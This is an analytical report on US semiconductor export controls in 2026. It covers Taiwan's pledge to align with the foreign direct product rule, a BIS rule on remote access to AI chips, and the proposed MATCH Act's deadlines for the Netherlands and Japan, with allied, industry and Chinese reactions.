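The United States has also tried offering trade benefits in return for export controls. Under a memorandum signed in January 2026 and an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade signed in February, it agreed to lower its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent, while Taiwanese companies pledged to invest at least $250 billion in the United States. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* adds that Taiwan will get preferential treatment in any US tariffs on chips, in view of its "economic and national security alignment".

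Under Article 5.2 of the agreement, Taiwan will align its export controls with the US foreign direct product rule for chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). That rule requires a US licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Just Security reads Article 5.2 as obliging Taiwan to write the rule into its own regulations. Yee (2026) is less certain, and asks in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* what "alignment" requires.

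The word could mean several things. Taiwan could copy the US rule and claim authority over goods made abroad with Taiwanese technology, which would be a large step for a government with few diplomatic partners. More modestly, it could require a Taiwanese licence to export goods that the US rule covers. Washington might also expect Taiwan to restrict the same foreign companies that the United States does.

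The economics ministry's plans seem closest to the modest reading. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reported in November that the ministry intended to align local rules with the American foreign direct product rule to keep Taiwan from becoming a route for smuggling chips to China. A Taiwan-based researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) advised the government to review the companies Washington had listed before 2022 and not to adopt every American designation automatically.

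Even the modest reading would change Taiwanese law considerably. Washington already required a US licence to sell advanced AI chips from Taiwan to China, but Taiwan did not treat unauthorised sales as a crime, according to a June Bloomberg report published in Taipei Times as *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026). The government has since moved towards penalties, and Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* describes one such plan. Leaders in Taipei had been uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had given Taiwan the world's fifth-largest stock market, according to The Business Times' version of the Bloomberg report, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align* (2026).

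Just Security suggests that Washington negotiate similar agreements with other allies. Taiwan may be a poor guide to how they would respond, since it faces a direct military threat from China and relies heavily on American support. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that bargaining over export controls in trade deals endangers the controls' long-term credibility. A government that adopts controls in exchange for lower tariffs has less reason to keep them when the tariffs change.

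Taiwan also has to align with American rules that are unsettled. In January 2025, BIS adopted a rule requiring extra checks on chip factories' customers, after chips made by Taiwan's TSMC had reached Huawei. Yee writes that in August 2026 the chair of the House committee on China was still pressing BIS to clarify that the rule remained in force.

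## Can the United States impose its chip controls on allied companies?

The United States already requires licences for many chips and machines that foreign companies make abroad. So far it has largely exempted chipmaking equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. Congress may soon end that exemption by passing the MATCH Act. The bill would give allies a deadline to match American controls and then apply those controls to their companies.

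### A Dutch machine under American law

Suppose ASML builds an immersion DUV machine in the Netherlands and sells it to SMIC in Shanghai. ASML needs a Dutch export licence, which is all Dutch law requires. But the machine contains chips, and almost every chip factory uses some American equipment or design software. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States claim authority over a foreign-made item because American technology, software or equipment was used to make it or a part of it. If BIS applied the rule to this sale, ASML would also need an American licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

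American components provide a second legal basis. A foreign product usually falls under US export law if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. BIS has already cut that threshold to zero for some chipmaking equipment. ASML's machines often use lasers from Cymer, its subsidiary in California.

The US government can punish a Dutch company even though it cannot inspect the company's factories at will. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a company that broke the rule could be fined, have its assets seized and lose access to American technology. ASML would find it very hard to build its machines without American parts.

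### From Huawei to the Dutch and Japanese exemption

The foreign direct product rule is decades old, but it became a major tool of chip policy in May 2020, when BIS used it against Huawei. The May version covered chips that Huawei had designed and that foreign factories made with American equipment. In August 2020, BIS extended it to almost any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the deal. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC without waiting for Taiwan to change its law, although chips made by TSMC later reached Huawei anyway.

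BIS applied similar rules to AI chips and supercomputers in October 2022, and to chipmaking equipment in December 2024. The 2024 rule covered certain foreign-made machines bound for China, and a wider range of equipment for particular Chinese chip factories. It exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. ASML's machine would therefore need only a Dutch licence if shipped from the Netherlands, but could need an American one if shipped from Singapore.

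Because of the exemption, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may still service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, including machines they could no longer sell there, while American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not. According to ChinaTalk, the United States tightened its own rules first and gave the Netherlands and Japan a grace period to follow. Many in Congress think the two allies have had enough time.

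### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The Trump administration has not substantially updated the equipment controls since December 2024, but it has extended American control over AI chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, deals with Chinese companies that use advanced chips over the internet in data centres outside China.

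An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several linked data centres. The rule also applies to American chips that a foreign company has built into its own servers.

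A data centre that already serves Chinese customers at this scale has 90 days to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. None of the five belongs to Wassenaar. Companies with American headquarters can avoid this requirement by reporting their shipments, so an American company's data centre in Singapore has an advantage over a local competitor. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules.

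The United States was able to take this step alone because most of the chips concerned are American designs. It has less control over chipmaking equipment, since some of the most important machines are Dutch or Japanese.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act would use the American technology in those machines to close that gap. Some accounts give allies 150 days to comply and others 240 because the bill has several versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced on 2 April, set 150 days, as did the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Later that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a rewritten text for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, set 240 days. Congressman Michael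 Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor, kept the 240-day deadline in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June for the annual defence bill.

| Version | Deadline for allies | Possible extension | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | 150 days | 90 days | 240 days |
| Senate bill, 13 April | 150 days | 90 days | 240 days |
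| House committee text, April | 240 days | 60 days | 300 days |
| House amendment for the defence bill, June | 240 days | 60 days | 300 days |

Under all four versions, allies would have to restrict exports of the most important machines to all of China, and of a much wider range of goods to advanced Chinese chip factories and China's own makers of chipmaking equipment. The April bills called for a policy of refusing licences, while the later House texts call for a presumption of refusal, which leaves a little more room for exceptions. Factories that foreign companies already own and run in China, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an, would be exempt from most of these limits.

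The first House bill names all immersion DUV machines, while the EU's common list covers only those that align a chip's layers to within 1.5 nanometres. The bill would therefore reach older models too. The June amendment identifies most machines by their entries in the American control list rather than by name. It also requires officials to consider components such as light sources, optics and lasers.

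The bill defines servicing broadly to include installation, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether at the factory or remotely.

If an ally misses the deadline, the Commerce Department must act. Under the June amendment, it would:

- restrict the most important machines exported from that country to anywhere in China;
- require an American licence for servicing in advanced Chinese chip factories;
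- prohibit exports from that country to those factories of any item that US law can reach.

The last category is very large because the bill includes any foreign product that has any amount of controlled American content or contains chips presumably made with the help of American technology. BIS could apply the controls directly, or indirectly by restricting American components and withdrawing exemptions for allies. It would write to the chief executives of affected companies to explain their duties and the penalties.

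An ally could escape the American controls later by adopting equivalent ones, but the American controls would apply again if the ally weakened its own. The House version of the act expires after five years, although a president could not withdraw the controls at will before then. ChinaTalk therefore overstates that version's effect when it says the act would make equipment controls almost immutable.

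The 2023 deal on chipmaking equipment makes the deadline look less extreme. Japan needed about six months to put its new controls into force and the Netherlands about seven, so both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one. Controls on servicing would probably take longer, because allied governments have much weaker powers over what their citizens do abroad than over listed exports. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, made a less favourable comparison with the Wassenaar Arrangement itself, which took almost three years to negotiate.

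### The defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Its supporters then tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) listed the MATCH Act among three export control bills that senators planned to include. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October.

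Senator Tim Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Politico reported that he signalled support for "a slate of bills" on chips on 3 December (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three bills to the defence package, which congressional leaders could release within days.

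The MATCH Act is probably one of the three bills, since it was one of them in July, but Politico described the bills as restrictions on chip sales, and the MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. The final wording also matters, because the Senate bill gives allies 150 days and the later House texts give them 240. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

### The case for forcing the issue

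Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that China cannot make its own advanced chips without these machines and probably won't be able to for years. Supporters of the bill also want to stop Chinese companies from buying equipment for an older factory and then moving it to a more advanced one, a loophole described in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. Countrywide controls would make this much harder because the buyer's stated purpose would matter less.

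The complaint about delay is also reasonable, since the Dutch took more than a year and a half after the 2023 deal to require licences for older DUV machines. A fixed deadline would limit such delays, but Chinese buyers would then know how long they had to stock up. To address this risk, the bill would require a report to Congress on steps against stockpiling for any extension.

In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, Congressman Jefferson Shreve says the bill would bring allies into line and also treat American companies fairly. ChinaTalk estimates that an allied toolmaker can earn as much as a quarter of its income from servicing in China, income its American competitors cannot earn.

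Restrictions on servicing could also affect China more than any other part of the bill. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, and some experts think the most advanced equipment would stop working within a year without these engineers. ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop production. Many of the engineers are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories or with local contractors. Chinese suppliers could also replace some parts, and Chinese etching and deposition machines are already nearly good enough for advanced chips. Lithography machines are much harder to replace, so a ban on servicing ASML's machines would probably do the most damage.

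### Objections from Europe and Japan

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls as a sovereign country. It raised the dispute at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, where Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on Politico's coverage, says several ministers raised the issue with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video.

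Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination on an equal footing and said that European controls were effective, with nothing leaking through them. American supporters of the bill would disagree, but much of what worries them is legal under European rules. Washington sees a gap in the controls when ASML services a machine in an advanced Chinese factory, for example, but the Dutch government permits such work and believes it is entitled to.

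Germany has its own companies to protect. Zeiss supplies ASML with optics and Trumpf supplies it with lasers, and the House texts mention both products as possible targets. Germany could therefore face the same deadline as the Netherlands.

Japan's public position on the bill is less clear, though Tokyo Electron has much to lose from a ban on servicing. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had told Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals needed to make cars.

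The United States has pressed its allies to follow its export controls before, and they have sometimes resisted. Just Security points out that the United States backed CoCom with the threat, under a 1951 law, of ending aid to countries that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc. European governments depended on American aid then, but later they were less willing to comply. In 1982, President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months.

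ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would meet less resistance than the pipeline order. Washington has negotiated over chip equipment for years, and the bill threatens a few companies' profits, whereas European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security. The Netherlands and Japan have also quietly accepted American use of the foreign direct product rule to stop smuggling through other countries. But it is much easier for the two governments to accept help against smugglers than to let Washington overrule their own licences. The Dutch government could comply under protest and become less willing to cooperate on the next control.

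### Chip companies want different things

Companies that design AI chips mostly want fewer controls. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the American restrictions a failure and said they had encouraged Chinese competitors. The MATCH Act would not directly stop Nvidia from selling its chips. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, is a bigger threat to the company. According to Faisal, it would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

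American toolmakers would also like to sell more to China, but if they must obey strict controls, they want Dutch and Japanese competitors to obey the same ones. In January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents the American chip industry, complained to BIS that American companies faced wider restrictions than foreign competitors and asked for controls that allies would adopt together.

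The later House texts partly meet this demand. They say that nothing in the bill directs officials to hold American companies to controls that allies do not match in practice. They also bar any extension of the deadline that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

SEMI, the trade body for chip equipment and materials suppliers, has members on both sides of this dispute. It criticised the extension of the Huawei rule in August 2020, warning that the change would discourage foreign customers from buying American equipment. This is still one of the main commercial arguments against extraterritorial controls. A foreign toolmaker that could lose sales because it uses an American part has a reason to find another supplier, although replacing some parts could take many years.

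ASML and its suppliers oppose wider controls, even if the same rules apply to American companies. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the American campaign seemed increasingly motivated by economics. Zeiss says the new measures would disproportionately burden European technology companies and could disrupt supply chains. Equal rules would cost allied companies more, because the bill would take away sales and servicing work that American companies have already lost.

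### China's response

China objects to the idea of an allied bloc that restricts its access to technology. In 2022, Chinese officials warned against creating a "new COCOM". They argue that such controls use security as a pretext to hold back another country's development and divide the world economy.

The Chinese embassy in Washington made a similar case against the three export control bills in July 2026. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, acknowledged that the defence bill was a domestic American matter but rejected adding negative content about China to it. In the statement Chow quotes, Liu said global supply chains grew out of market forces and companies' own choices, and that disrupting them served nobody's interest. He called on the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" and to respect free trade rules.

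In April 2026 China also issued regulations against what it considers improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. According to Just Security, the regulations allow Chinese authorities to forbid foreign companies operating in China from complying with foreign laws that assert such jurisdiction. If the MATCH Act passed and the Netherlands missed the deadline, American law could bar ASML's staff in Shanghai from repairing a machine, and a Chinese order could bar ASML from refusing the repair on those grounds. ASML would then risk penalties in one country or the other.

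Just Security argues that allies could remove the conflict by adopting the controls themselves, because China could no longer object to an American extraterritorial rule. This would probably work for machines that ASML exports from the Netherlands. Servicing is more difficult, since ASML and Tokyo Electron employ many of their engineers in China. A Dutch or Japanese ban on those engineers' work would also be extraterritorial, and China could use the same regulations against it.
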